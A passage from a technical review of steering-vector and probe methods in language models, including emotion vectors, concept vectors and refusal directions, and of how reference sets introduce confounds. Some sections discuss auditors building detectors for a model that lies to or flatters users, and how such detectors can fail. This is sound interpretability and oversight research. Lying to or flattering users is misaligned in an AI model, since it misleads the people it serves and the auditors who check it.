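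The solution exists only if γ is less than n/m, which means that α must be below 1. Li and colleagues see the smaller range as an advantage because it makes the setting easier to choose. In the worked example, values of α between 0.82 and 1 find the behaviour. But if the topic's reference variance were 7 instead of 9, finding the behaviour would require α above 1.08, which this version does not allow. The method can therefore fail when the reference set's topics vary too little, even if the set contains none of the behaviour.

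### Behaviours that do not vary

All of these methods remove each set's average before comparing the sets. Severson and colleagues' model does this with μ_target and μ_reference, which keep any difference in averages out of W. These methods therefore can't detect a behaviour that is present to the same degree in every target text.

The additive model shows how quickly the signal fades. If a share p of the texts show a behaviour with vector b, the behaviour contributes this much variance along b:

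p(1 − p) × (length of b)²

If lying adds a vector b of length 1 to the activations, the variance it adds along b is 0.25 when half of the target texts contain a lie, 0.09 when 90% do, and 0 when all of them do. A difference of means therefore works well on a target set that contains only lies, but contrastive PCA can't find b there because b adds no variance. If half of the target replies are lies and the reference replies are all honest, both methods can work, because the difference of means still contains half of b.

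In *HeadEdit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a centred method can miss. HeadEdit corrects three kinds of error: refusing harmless requests, calling tools unnecessarily, and giving in to a user's false claims. For each prompt, they paired a good completion with a bad one and took the difference between the two final-layer activations. They then subtracted the average difference from each pair's difference, aiming to remove the tone and format that the bad completions shared, and ran PCA on the results. To correct the model, they shrank or reversed the part of its final activation that lay along the leading components, just before the model converted the activation into next-token scores.

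The average they subtracted is itself a difference of means, and it contains whatever part of the behaviour is the same in every pair. He and colleagues checked how much of its squared length, or energy, the leading components still captured on the tool-calling task:

| Model | 4 components | 8 components |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.0% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.4% | 43.0% |

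Eight random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions would capture about 0.3% of the average direction's energy, so centring did not erase that direction. The contrast is probably stronger in some pairs than in others, and PCA can pick up that variation. Still, PCA missed more than half of the energy in Llama. He et al. suggest, without testing it, that Llama enters its tool-calling mode in much the same way whichever tool it calls, while the variation between pairs reflects the particular tool and its inputs.

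They fix this by using the average direction as one of the eight and filling the other seven places with components perpendicular to it. At the same steering strength, this raised Llama's accuracy in deciding whether to call a tool from 65.6% to 66.8%, and the share of necessary calls it still made from 94.0% to 97.5%. These gains are small and come from one model on one task.

One of the paper's baselines steers with the average difference, as Panickssery and colleagues did, and another steers with the first principal component of the centred differences. Both use the same pairs and search the same layers and strengths. Across nine combinations of model and task, steering with the average gave higher accuracy in five, lower in three and the same in one. The differences ranged from 6.3 percentage points in its favour to 1.7 against it. One of its largest gains over centred PCA, 70.0% against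 64.3%, was for Llama on the tool task, where centred PCA had captured the least of the average direction. However, that measurement was at the final layer, and these baselines act on earlier ones.

Keeping the average has a cost, because it also restores any tone or format that all the bad completions share.

### Removing the main components of neutral text

Another common recipe starts from a difference of means and uses the variation in a reference set only to clean it. The researcher collects neutral text, runs PCA on its activations, and keeps the leading components until they explain a chosen share of the variance, often 50%. If those components are the columns of U, the cleaned direction is

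cleaned v = v − U Uᵀ v

The subtraction removes the part of v that lies along the main components of neutral text. A behaviour that is constant across the target set remains, because it is part of the average that the method starts from.

Cleaning can help a great deal even when the original direction is nearly right. Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers. The first reflects some property of ordinary text and has a standard deviation of 20. The second has a standard deviation of 1, and an emotion raises it by 2. The measured difference of means is (0.4, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the emotion axis. It is still a poor detector, because the first number varies so much that even a small weight on it adds a lot of noise to the score. With normally distributed noise, its AUROC is about 0.64. Removing the first number gives (0, 2) and raises the AUROC to 0.92. The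 0.4 does not have to come from a confound, because with 5,000 texts in each set, chance alone would typically produce an error of that size.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* reports something similar in two small Qwen2.5 models. The researchers computed a direction for each of eight emotions from 7,417 labelled texts by subtracting the average of the other seven, then used 12,810 neutral texts to find components to remove from the directions. At the layers they selected, a single component explained more than 99% of the neutral variance, so they removed only that one. Averaged over all layers and emotions, the AUROC rose from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one.

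Cleaning also improved steering. The researchers subtracted the average of the four negative emotion directions from the average of the four positive ones and added the result to the models' activations. After cleaning, adding a vector of the same size shifted the models' sentiment judgements 3.5 to 8 times as far. But classifiers trained on the eight emotion scores to predict sentiment became less accurate in all four tests, by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. One likely reason is that a trained classifier can already combine the scores so that the unwanted component cancels, so cleaning adds little.

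### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

The best-known use of this recipe produced the 171 emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues published in April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. Every emotion has the same topics in the same proportions, so the average effect of topic cancels when the researchers subtract the mean over emotions. They read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the intended emotion was present.

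To clean the vectors, the researchers removed the components that explained 50% of the variance in emotionally neutral transcripts. This smoothed some of the fluctuation in scores from one token to the next. The main findings also held with the uncleaned vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues think some confounds from the stories probably remain.

One of their checks used a prompt in which a user says they have taken some amount of Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the number of milligrams. As the dose became dangerous, the score for "afraid" rose and the score for "calm" fell. A direction that had picked up only a style of storytelling would be unlikely to respond this way.

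Anthropic published its prompt for writing neutral dialogues but not the dialogues themselves, so other researchers have had to write their own neutral text. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used the prompt to generate 500 dialogues, along with a new set of 205,200 stories, and computed the vectors in Gemma 2 27B. Cleaning removed 18% of their variance, which limits how much emotional content it can have removed overall, though a particular emotion could have lost more. The main axis of the cleaned vectors correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.81 in Claude. On ordinary documents, however, at least 52% of the vectors scored highest on a token that does not express a concept, so other influences remained.

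Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, reused the recipe to study simulated witnesses for training lawyers. They computed 23 emotion vectors in Llama 3.1 8B from 125 stories per emotion, subtracted the mean over emotions, and removed the components that explained 50% of the variance in 250 neutral stories. They tested the vectors on 40 held-out stories per emotion by ranking all 23 emotions for each story. The correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9, compared with 12 for guessing. This supports the recipe as a whole but not the cleaning step in particular, because they report no rank for the uncleaned vectors.

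The test also covers only stories, but the researchers went on to score testimony from real and simulated depositions. Cleaning helps a detector by removing its sensitivity to the main variation in neutral text, so the neutral text should resemble the text being scored. Neutral stories may not vary in the ways that testimony does, for example between one-word answers and long evasive ones. Vetticaden and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory.

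Vectors that rank emotions correctly may still not steer a model as expected. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, computed all 171 emotion vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, using 200 factual question-and-answer dialogues as the neutral text. On 12 short messages that imply an emotion without naming it, the correct emotion ranked first of 12 in nine cases and had an average rank of 1.33. Hong then repeated a test in which Claude had chosen between pairs of activities. In Claude, the emotions associated with a stronger preference for an activity also strengthened that preference when researchers added their vectors (a correlation of 0.85). In Llama, the correlation was negative (−0.96), and the changes in preference were tiny. Hong attributes the reversal to positive emotions strongly suppressing unsafe activities when their vectors are added. The tests also differed in that Hong steered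 at one layer and Anthropic at several.

Subtracting the mean over emotions removes the constant offset that all activations share, but removing neutral components may leave it in place, because PCA normally describes variation around an average. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) describes a two-step method for Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B that averages the activations over nine stories per emotion and then removes the components that explain 50% of the variance in 40 neutral stories. The resulting vectors can still contain the offset.

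### When neutral text contains the behaviour

Cleaning can delete the behaviour itself if the behaviour is a major source of variation in the neutral text. Take the topic, behaviour and noise axes again, and suppose that the difference of means is (0.8, 1, 0), so that it contains some topic as well as the behaviour. The outcome of cleaning depends on the variances in the neutral text and on the share of variance that the researcher decides to remove:

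| Neutral variances (topic, behaviour, noise) | Share to explain | Components removed | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 0.5, 1 | 50% | Topic | (0, 1, 0) |
| 9, 3, 1 | 50% | Topic | (0, 1, 0) |
| 9, 3, 1 | 70% | Topic and behaviour | (0, 0, 0) |
| 9, 12, 1 | 50% | Behaviour | (0.8, 0, 0) |

The second row has the same contamination that made contrastive PCA fail at every α, but here it does no harm. In the last row, cleaning removes the behaviour and keeps the confound, so the auditor gets a pure topic direction. A behaviour that is constant throughout the neutral text would not cause this problem, because it adds no variance. It could still cancel out of the difference of means if the researcher used the same text as the reference set for that step.

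For an auditor, the danger is greatest when the target behaviour is common. An auditor building a lie detector would naturally use a sample of the model's ordinary replies as the neutral text. If the model flatters users or distorts the truth in many of those replies but not in others, that variation could be among the leading components, and cleaning would make the detector worse at finding the behaviour. The amount that cleaning removes doesn't reliably show whether this has happened, because a large change can also be an improvement, as it was in the Qwen models. A better check is to test the direction before and after cleaning on labelled examples that weren't used to compute it.

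## Experiments where the true direction or the confound is known

Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that researchers currently have no way to identify the true representation of a behaviour in a model. In an ordinary language model, they therefore cannot check how close an estimated direction for lying or flattery is to the correct one. Successful steering is only indirect evidence, since a direction can change a model's behaviour while also containing confounds.

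Researchers can score a method against a known answer by planting a confound in ordinary data or by generating artificial activations from a direction they have chosen. However, they learn nothing from a planted confound about confounds that nobody planted, and artificial activations may be tidier than real ones.

### AxBench

The main planted-confound test uses AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Its concepts, such as fishing, dog training and references to islands, come from automatically written descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents. These latents are units of a learned dictionary that splits activations into many rarely active parts. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while being steered towards a concept. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept, how closely it relates to the instruction and how fluent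 it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes the score 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5.

On average, a difference of means detected concepts as well as any other method, with an AUROC of 0.942. It scored only 0.239 for steering, compared with 0.894 for prompting the model. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 for detection, so the detection result is less impressive than it looks. The target texts for a concept answer instructions from one genre (text, code or mathematics), while the reference texts cover all three. A direction can therefore pick up genre as well as the difference in author.

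### Contrastive Covariance Steering

Xenos and colleagues designed Contrastive Covariance Steering (October 2026) to remove confounds like these. It treats each concept as a class and uses all the other classes as the reference set. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the grand mean from each class's average to get that class's displacement, δ.
2. For each class, compute a scatter matrix, which adds the class's displacement to its covariance: scatter = covariance + δδᵀ.
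3. Apply contrastive PCA to these matrices: subtract r times the average scatter of the other classes from the target's scatter, and keep the top k eigenvectors.
4. Project the target's δ onto the space that those eigenvectors span. The result is the steering vector.

Because scatter includes displacement, the method can also find a behaviour that is constant across the target set, which ordinary contrastive PCA misses.

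To test whether Contrastive Covariance Steering removes confounds, Xenos and colleagues took ten AxBench concepts, sorted the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. The balanced set kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the examples in the skewed set came from one topic. They compared the method, which did not use topic labels, with an oracle that used the true labels to find and delete the topic direction.

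With the skewed set, the unprojected vector (δ itself) had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic made up 72% of its squared length. Its AxBench score was 0.306, down 46% from 0.565 with the balanced set. Projection reduced the cosine to 0.071 and raised the score to 0.543. The oracle scored 0.583, so projection closed about 86% of the gap between the unprojected vector and the oracle. The projected vector's score was 12% lower with the skewed set than with the balanced set, which puts its balanced-set score at about 0.62. This is higher than the unprojected vector's score with that set, so projection also helped without a planted confound.

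### Confounds that only the target has

The planted topic was a favourable case because the other classes also contained texts on that topic. The formula implies that a confound found only in the target set would not be removed.

Suppose there are ten classes and three perpendicular axes of equal scale, for a behaviour, a topic (finance) and a writing style. Every target text shows the behaviour and has the style, and 90% are about finance. In each of the other nine classes, 20% of the texts are about finance, and none show the behaviour or have the style. With no other noise and a single eigenvector (k = 1), the cosines of the resulting vector with the three axes are:

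| Vector | Behaviour | Finance | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprojected | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Projected, r = 1 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Projected, r = 10 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Projected, r = 30 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.70 |

A weight of 1 barely reduces the finance component, because the target's scatter along that axis (0.49) is about three times that of the other classes (0.16). A larger weight removes most of it. No weight separates the style from the behaviour, because the two have exactly the same pattern across the ten classes. An auditor who collects lies with one prompt template and every other behaviour from ordinary chats would have this problem, and would need reference texts that use the template but contain no lies.

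Adding more classes to the reference set makes a unique confound less likely, but raises the chance that some classes share part of the target behaviour. Xenos and colleagues varied the number of other concepts in the reference set for 20 target concepts from AxBench. Adding just 5–10 concepts to the concept-free texts markedly improved steering. The average score was 0.811 with 10 concepts, peaked at 0.814 with 20 and fell with 50. They suggest that a large pool may add noise or concepts correlated with the target.

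### Results on ordinary benchmarks

Xenos and colleagues also compared the method with six other steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used AxBench, the Big Five personality traits, seven emotions and TruthfulQA. Their method had the highest score of any steering method in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On AxBench, it scored 48–70% higher than the next best steering method and 75–151% higher than an ordinary difference of means. These are the results for Gemma, with AxBench scored out of 2 and the others out of 100:

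| Benchmark | No steering | Difference of means | Contrastive Covariance Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Personality | 60.7 | 77.2 | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Emotion | 23.2 | 78.9 | 89.4 | 76.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.5 | 84.8 | 92.2 | 71.9 |

Prompting performed best on AxBench in all three models, but the new method outperformed it on the other benchmarks. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen on five AxBench concepts, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 93% to 80% with the new method and from 91% to 71% with prompting.

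The researchers tuned k and r for each concept, while most of the other methods had only a steering strength to tune. With k fixed at 32 and r at 1, their method still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 combinations, so the extra tuning does not explain most of its advantage. The lead depends on how much fluency and relevance the researchers required. Their usual minimum score for personality and emotion was 85 out of 100. At 90, the rival method Linear-AcT did better on personality, although it had no usable setting for one trait in Gemma.

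In a blind test of the AxBench ranking, 23 people rated 296 answers from four steering methods and the unsteered model. Their ratings put the five in the same order as the language-model judge's did. The new method scored 1.01 with both, and no other method scored above 0.66 with either. The people and the judge agreed much less on individual answers, with a correlation of 0.55 for the presence of the concept and 0.19 for fluency.

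These benchmarks show that the vectors steer well, but they don't show that removing confounds is the reason. In 5 of the 21 combinations of emotion and model, tuning selected r = 0, which ignores the scatter of the other classes. The projection must help in some other way in those cases, perhaps by discarding noise along directions where the target has little scatter.

On AxBench, the grand mean seems to matter about as much as the projection. Projecting the grand-mean vector raised that vector's score by 0.17–0.19, while the full method beat the ordinary difference of means by 0.36–0.47. One likely reason the grand mean helps is that GPT-4o mini wrote the examples for every concept, so using the other concepts as the reference cancels most of the difference in author.

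The words that the vectors point toward give some direct evidence that the new method's vectors are cleaner. For a concept about dates in computer code, the top three words for Qwen's difference-of-means vector were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while the top three for the new method's vector were fragments of date-handling code, such as "=datetime". This is only one example, and the researchers chose it as an illustration.

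### Artificial activations with a known direction

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested whether simple statistics can show how close a difference of means is to the true direction. They generated artificial activations with superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Each activation was a sum of one target feature and 20–120 active background features, drawn from a dictionary of up to 100 times as many features as dimensions. The target feature was slightly stronger on average in the target set than in the reference set, while the background features had the same distribution in both. The researchers ran 6,000 simulations with 400 pairs of activations each.

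They tested four statistics. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two sets. Mean alignment is the average cosine similarity between each pair's own difference and the overall difference of means. Manifold capacity measures how easily the two clouds of points come apart when projected into fewer dimensions, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the pair differences really occupy. This table gives each one's rank correlation with the cosine between the estimated and true directions, and the range of its correlations with steering success in six real models:

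| Statistic | Closeness to true direction (artificial data) | Steering success (real models) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.91 | 0.69–0.82 |
| Mean alignment | 0.90 | 0.63–0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.43 | 0.47–0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.42 | 0.16–0.39 |

The 0.91 is less informative than it seems. Because the background has the same distribution in both sets, it contains no unshared confound, and the estimated direction can be wrong only through sampling error. If the background also varies independently within each pair, simple algebra gives, for n texts in each set,

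cosine² ≈ 1 − 1 / (n × signal-to-noise ratio)

With n fixed at 400, the ratio almost determines the cosine unless there is a confound. For example, if the behaviour adds a vector of length 1 and the total variance within the two sets is 100, the ratio is typically 0.0125 and the cosine 0.89, including sampling error. If a perpendicular confound of length 2 is then added to every target text and to no reference text, the ratio rises to 0.0525. The formula gives a cosine of 0.98 for this ratio, but the actual cosine falls to 0.44. The experiment therefore supports using the ratio to check whether there are enough data, but not to test for confounds.

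### Predicting steering success in real models

The correlations with steering success come from 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how quickly a model's preference for the target answer rose as they increased the steering strength. The signal-to-noise ratio still predicted steering success well after they controlled for layer or for dataset, with a pooled correlation of 0.74 in both cases.

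Earlier work on Llama 2 7B Chat found a similar pattern. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours, using 250 pairs for each. Steering made the target answer less likely for about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering worked better and backfired less often when the pair differences pointed in similar directions. The same was true when the two sets were better separated along the difference of means, measured as the gap between their averages relative to their spread.

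Braun's thesis extends this analysis. Individual pair differences were about twice as long as their average vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable, whose differences pointed in more varied directions and so cancelled more when averaged. These ratios correspond to a typical cosine with the steering vector of about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least.

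Braun also varied the prompts, for example by adding instructions or sample answers that encouraged the behaviour in one set and discouraged it in the other. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompts had cosines as low as 0.07, yet no kind of prompt was clearly better for steering, so similar steering success doesn't imply similar directions. If there is one true direction, two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 can't both be close to it, because at least one must have a cosine of 0.73 or less with it. Part of the disagreement may arise because some prompts ended before the answer and others included it, so the activations came from different points in the text.

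In both studies, the test questions came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so a confound that accompanies the target answer throughout a dataset could improve both the separation and the measured steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai guarded against one such confound by assigning the answer letters at random.

### What good separation does not show

Good separation shows that two sets differ, but not which of their differences is responsible, and the separation may not hold for new texts. For all 36 behaviours, Braun trained a linear discriminant on 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and measured separation on the same activations. In the example shown for a less steerable behaviour, the two sets overlapped along the difference of means but not along the discriminant. However, when each activation contains more numbers than there are activations, some direction will almost always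 separate the two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random.

Testing on new texts solves that problem but doesn't remove confounds. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) takes an AUROC of 1.000 to mean that a model's internal state already encodes the distinction between two conditions unambiguously. If the conditions also differ in format, a probe could reach the same score by detecting the format.

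AxBench also found a gap between detection and steering, as Sadeghi and Becker did. Linear probes detected concepts almost as well as differences of means (0.940 against 0.942) but steered less than half as well (0.098 against 0.239). This is compatible with the correlations above because they compare datasets and layers using one method, whereas AxBench compares methods on the same data. Separation may therefore help predict which behaviours will be easy to steer but be a poor guide to which of several directions to use.

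*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) shows that the direction with the higher signal-to-noise ratio can be the wrong one to choose. It compares two directions for picking the correct answer to a question. One is the difference between correct and incorrect answers. The other, the "standard" direction, also contains what correct and incorrect answers have in common, which the paper calls "answer-ness". The standard direction had a signal-to-noise ratio of 27–60, compared with 8–15 for the first, but it was worse at picking the correct answer in every configuration tested.

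The same problem can arise when both sets consist of answers to the same task. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers a task in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. If the model's failures are mostly in one class, subtracting failures from successes gives a direction for preferring one label rather than for better reasoning. Using the first principal component instead did not help, and steering with it reduced accuracy to 44.2% on cases where the statement does follow. The paper lists one remedy as balancing successes and failures within each class, so that the label cancels. This could make the two sets harder to separate even as it improves the direction.

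## Experiments that change only the reference set

Researchers can measure how much an estimated direction depends on the reference set by keeping the target texts fixed, swapping the reference set and seeing how the direction changes. They don't need to know the behaviour's true direction to do this. Few studies run exactly this experiment, but several come close.

### Five references for the same mathematical concepts

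The cleanest case comes from an appendix to *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, which Silvère Gangloff published in November 2026. Llama 3.1 8B generated up to 90 short texts about each of 201 mathematical concepts, such as rings, metric spaces and proof by induction. Gangloff instructed it not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts named it anyway. He then ran the texts through four other models and recorded their activations at the last token of each text.

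For 136 of the concepts, the appendix keeps the target texts fixed and compares five ways of subtracting a reference:

- subtract non-mathematical text, such as passages about cooking or law
- subtract generic mathematical text
- subtract generic mathematical text, then delete a "mathematics direction" (generic mathematics minus the non-mathematical text)
- subtract generic mathematical text, then delete the ten leading principal components of all the texts
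- subtract the grand mean over all the concepts

The table gives the results for R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. "Own texts" is the AUROC for telling a concept's texts from all the others. "Parent" is the AUROC for telling a structure's parent from unrelated structures, based on how high the structure's texts score on each. A structure's parent is the next more general structure. For example, the parent of "abelian group" is "group".

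| Reference | Mean cosine between concepts | Own texts | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-mathematical text | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Generic mathematics | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Generic mathematics, mathematics direction deleted | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Generic mathematics, ten components deleted | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Grand mean | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Across all four models, subtracting a single reference set gave mean cosines of 0.68 to 0.84. If each vector is the sum of a shared part and its own perpendicular part, a cosine of 0.80 means that the shared part accounts for 80% of the squared length. A researcher who saw only these vectors might conclude that the model barely distinguishes a ring from a tree. An auditor who computed directions for lying, flattery and refusal by subtracting ordinary web text could likewise conclude that the model barely distinguishes those behaviours.

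Using generic mathematics as the reference set lowered the mean cosine only from 0.80 to 0.73, so matching the subject did not solve the problem. When Gangloff steered strongly with the resulting vectors, 94% of the output words were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore". Neither random directions nor the mathematics direction had this effect. The texts about concepts probably contained more step-by-step derivation than the generic texts, which would make style an unshared confound even though the subject matched.

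Deleting ten principal components made it easier to match the vectors to their own texts, almost as much as subtracting the grand mean did, but left the vectors pointing in similar directions, with mean cosines of 0.75 to 0.78. Vectors that add up to zero must have an average cosine close to zero, whatever they represent, so the grand mean's 0.00 is not in itself evidence of quality. The last column is better evidence, with a score of 0.90 for the grand mean and 0.82 for the next best method. The gap was similar in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model (0.91 against 0.83).

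The reference also affected steering. Gangloff added the vectors for 53 concepts, one at a time, while the models answered questions such as "How many seconds are in a week?", then had the models reread the answers without steering. With the grand mean as the reference, the answers' scores moved in the intended direction for 91% of the concepts in the larger model and 68% in the smaller one. With generic mathematics, the figures were 79% and 55%. But in a related test on the same kind of question, a language-model judge rated steered and unsteered answers as equally about the concept in at least 95% of comparisons. The better reference therefore improved a score computed from the vectors without making the models write about the concept.

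### Comparing the vectors with word counts

Mathematics has an advantage over emotions as a test because definitions fix exactly how its concepts relate. Every field is a ring, and every ring is built on an abelian group. Gangloff drew these inclusions as a graph and asked which parts of it the vectors captured after the grand mean was subtracted from them.

The scores reflected how close two structures are, but not which one includes the other. In R1-Qwen-7B, texts about a structure scored 42% as high on a more general structure three steps away as texts about the general structure itself did, and 26% as high at five steps. If the scores also reflected inclusion, texts about fields should score relatively high on "ring", and texts about rings lower on "field", since most rings are not fields. Over 520 such pairs, the expected order held in 54–59% of cases, which is not clearly different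 from half. More general structures also scored no higher than unrelated structures at the same distance (AUROC 0.49–0.55). The 0.90 in the table is compatible with this, because a parent is only one step away and most unrelated structures are far away.

Gangloff then repeated the analysis without a language model, using the same subtraction but replacing the activations with weighted counts of the words and word pairs in each text, compressed to 512 numbers. The scores again fell with distance and again did not reflect the direction of inclusion. The word counts were also better at recognising a concept's own texts, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.72–0.79 for the models' middle and later layers. After Gangloff removed the part of the models' scores that word counts could predict, the remainder no longer fell with distance.

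So vocabulary alone could explain all of the structure that the vectors captured. The models may still represent more than vocabulary, and the comparison slightly disadvantages them because the activations at a text's last token contain only part of what they have computed about the text. With activations averaged over the whole text, the AUROC rose to 0.95–0.97. Still, the test takes little compute and is easy to copy. If word counts separate an auditor's lies from the honest replies as well as a direction does, the direction's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents lying.

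### Recovering the relation that was missing

The vectors tracked whether a text was about a property, not whether the object it described had that property. In an abelian group, the order in which you combine two elements makes no difference. The integers under addition are an abelian group, but S₃, the group of the six ways of rearranging three objects, is not. Texts about S₃ still scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers did. Gangloff's explanation is that S₃ is the standard first example of a group where order matters, so texts about it discuss the property at length. Negation also had little effect, with "ℤ is not a field" scoring about the same as "ℤ is a field" (ℤ being the integers).

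This test rarely applies to emotion vectors, since a text about anger is usually angry too. It applies more to lying, as it does to mathematics, because a text can be about lying without containing a lie. An honest explanation of how con artists work is entirely about deception, so a direction computed from texts about lying might score it higher than a short, flat lie.

The models did represent the missing relation. Gangloff trained a linear probe on true and false statements of the form "x is a c" and tested it on structures absent from its training data. The hard cases were near misses, where the object belongs to the parent structure but not to the structure itself, such as calling S₃ abelian. The probe separated near misses from statements about genuine members with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one. A probe trained on word counts scored 0.20.

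A difference of means could recover some of this too, with a different recipe. Gangloff asked the models questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?" and recorded the activation at the end of the object's name, before the question mentions the structure. The new direction for a structure was the average over its members minus the average over non-members. In the larger model, it separated members from non-members with these AUROCs, always on objects that had not helped to compute it:

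| Scored on | Original concept vector | Question direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts about the objects | 0.54–0.59 | 0.73–0.89 |
| Questions about the objects | 0.44–0.52 | 0.82–0.89 |

The new recipe changed the texts, the token and the reference all at once, so we can't credit the improvement to the reference alone. Gangloff proposes trying every combination of the three next. On ordinary texts, the new direction also got at most two of six closely matched comparisons right, such as the integers against S₃, so it may mostly pick up broad kinds of object. Still, an auditor who had stopped at the first recipe would have wrongly concluded that no difference of means could find the relation.

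### Four pools of requests and refusals

Refusal directions usually come from comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmless requests that it answered. These sets differ in both the request and the response. To allow the two differences to be separated, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sorted requests into four pools: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, and harmless and answered.

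Let r be the vector that refusing adds, h the vector for a harmful request, and g their interaction. Three of the possible comparisons then contain:

- usual direction (harmful and refused minus harmless and answered): h + r + g
- refusal among harmful requests (refused minus answered): r + g
- refusal among harmless requests (refused minus answered): r

If refusing changed the activations in the same way whatever the request, g would be zero and the two directions that hold harmfulness fixed would coincide. In Gemma 2 9B they were far apart:

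| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Usual direction and refusal among harmful requests | 0.47 |
| Usual direction and refusal among harmless requests | 0.10 |
| Refusal among harmful and refusal among harmless requests | 0.28 |

If h and r were perpendicular and equally long, with no interaction, the usual direction would have a cosine of 0.71 with the direction for refusal among harmless requests. The measured cosine was only 0.10, and sampling error can't explain the gap. Repeated estimates of the usual direction had an average cosine of 0.92 with each other, and repeated estimates of the direction for refusal among harmless requests averaged 0.77. With that much noise, two identical underlying directions would still have shown a cosine of about 0.84.

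The 0.28 could reflect a large interaction, or it could come from differences between the requests themselves. The model's behaviour determined which pool each request went into. A harmless request that the model refused probably contains alarming words, and a harmful request that it answered may be mild or disguised. The refused and answered pools contain different requests even when both are labelled "harmful", so each of these directions could include differences in wording as well as in refusal.

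Joad and colleagues also tested how stable the usual direction is. They computed it 100 times, each time from 32 refused harmful requests and 32 answered harmless ones, drawn from pools of 11,872 and 8,048. The average cosine with the direction from the full pools was 0.96, and the lowest was 0.90. That is very stable by the standards of this field, so 64 requests are enough to estimate this particular difference.

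The direction can be stable across samples without representing refusal, because every sample comes from the same pools, with harmful requests on one side and harmless requests on the other. More data reduces the sampling error but does not change h. Changing the source of the requests is a harder test. XSTest is a benchmark whose harmless prompts look dangerous, such as one asking how to "annihilate" bed bugs, so a comparison within it should cancel some of the alarming wording. The usual direction computed from XSTest had an average cosine of only 0.70 with those from the large pools. Joad and colleagues describe the stable direction as "specific to the harmful-vs-benign contrast", not as a general axis of refusal.

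### Eleven kinds of refusal against one reference

In the same study, Joad and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, changing the target while keeping the reference nearly fixed. They computed directions for 11 kinds of request that a model should decline, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions too incomplete to answer, and questions that treat the model as human. For ten of the 11, the reference was the same pool of harmless requests.

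Cosines between the 11 directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically 0.4–0.6. Directions from repeated samples of a single kind had average cosines of 0.97–0.99, so the kinds clearly differ by more than chance. Hate speech and help with crimes were the most alike. The lowest cosine was between incomplete questions and XSTest, the only one with its own reference set. Among the ten that shared a reference set, the lowest was 0.13.

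Topic could explain these differences, so the researchers had a language model label the topic of every request that should be declined. Most topics appeared in several kinds of refusal, and politics and law appeared in all 11, so topic alone is unlikely to explain the differences.

The datasets are harder to rule out. The shared harmless requests came from a collection called WildGuardMix. One set of unsafe requests came from there too, so any house style cancels in that comparison. The other nine targets came from two other collections, SorryBench and CoCoNot, so their directions contain the difference between collections as well. To see whether this matters, take the four CoCoNot kinds that have nothing to do with safety, and average their published cosines with the safety directions from each collection:

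| Source of the safety requests | Average cosine with CoCoNot's four non-safety kinds |
|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| SorryBench | 0.48 |
| CoCoNot | 0.64 |

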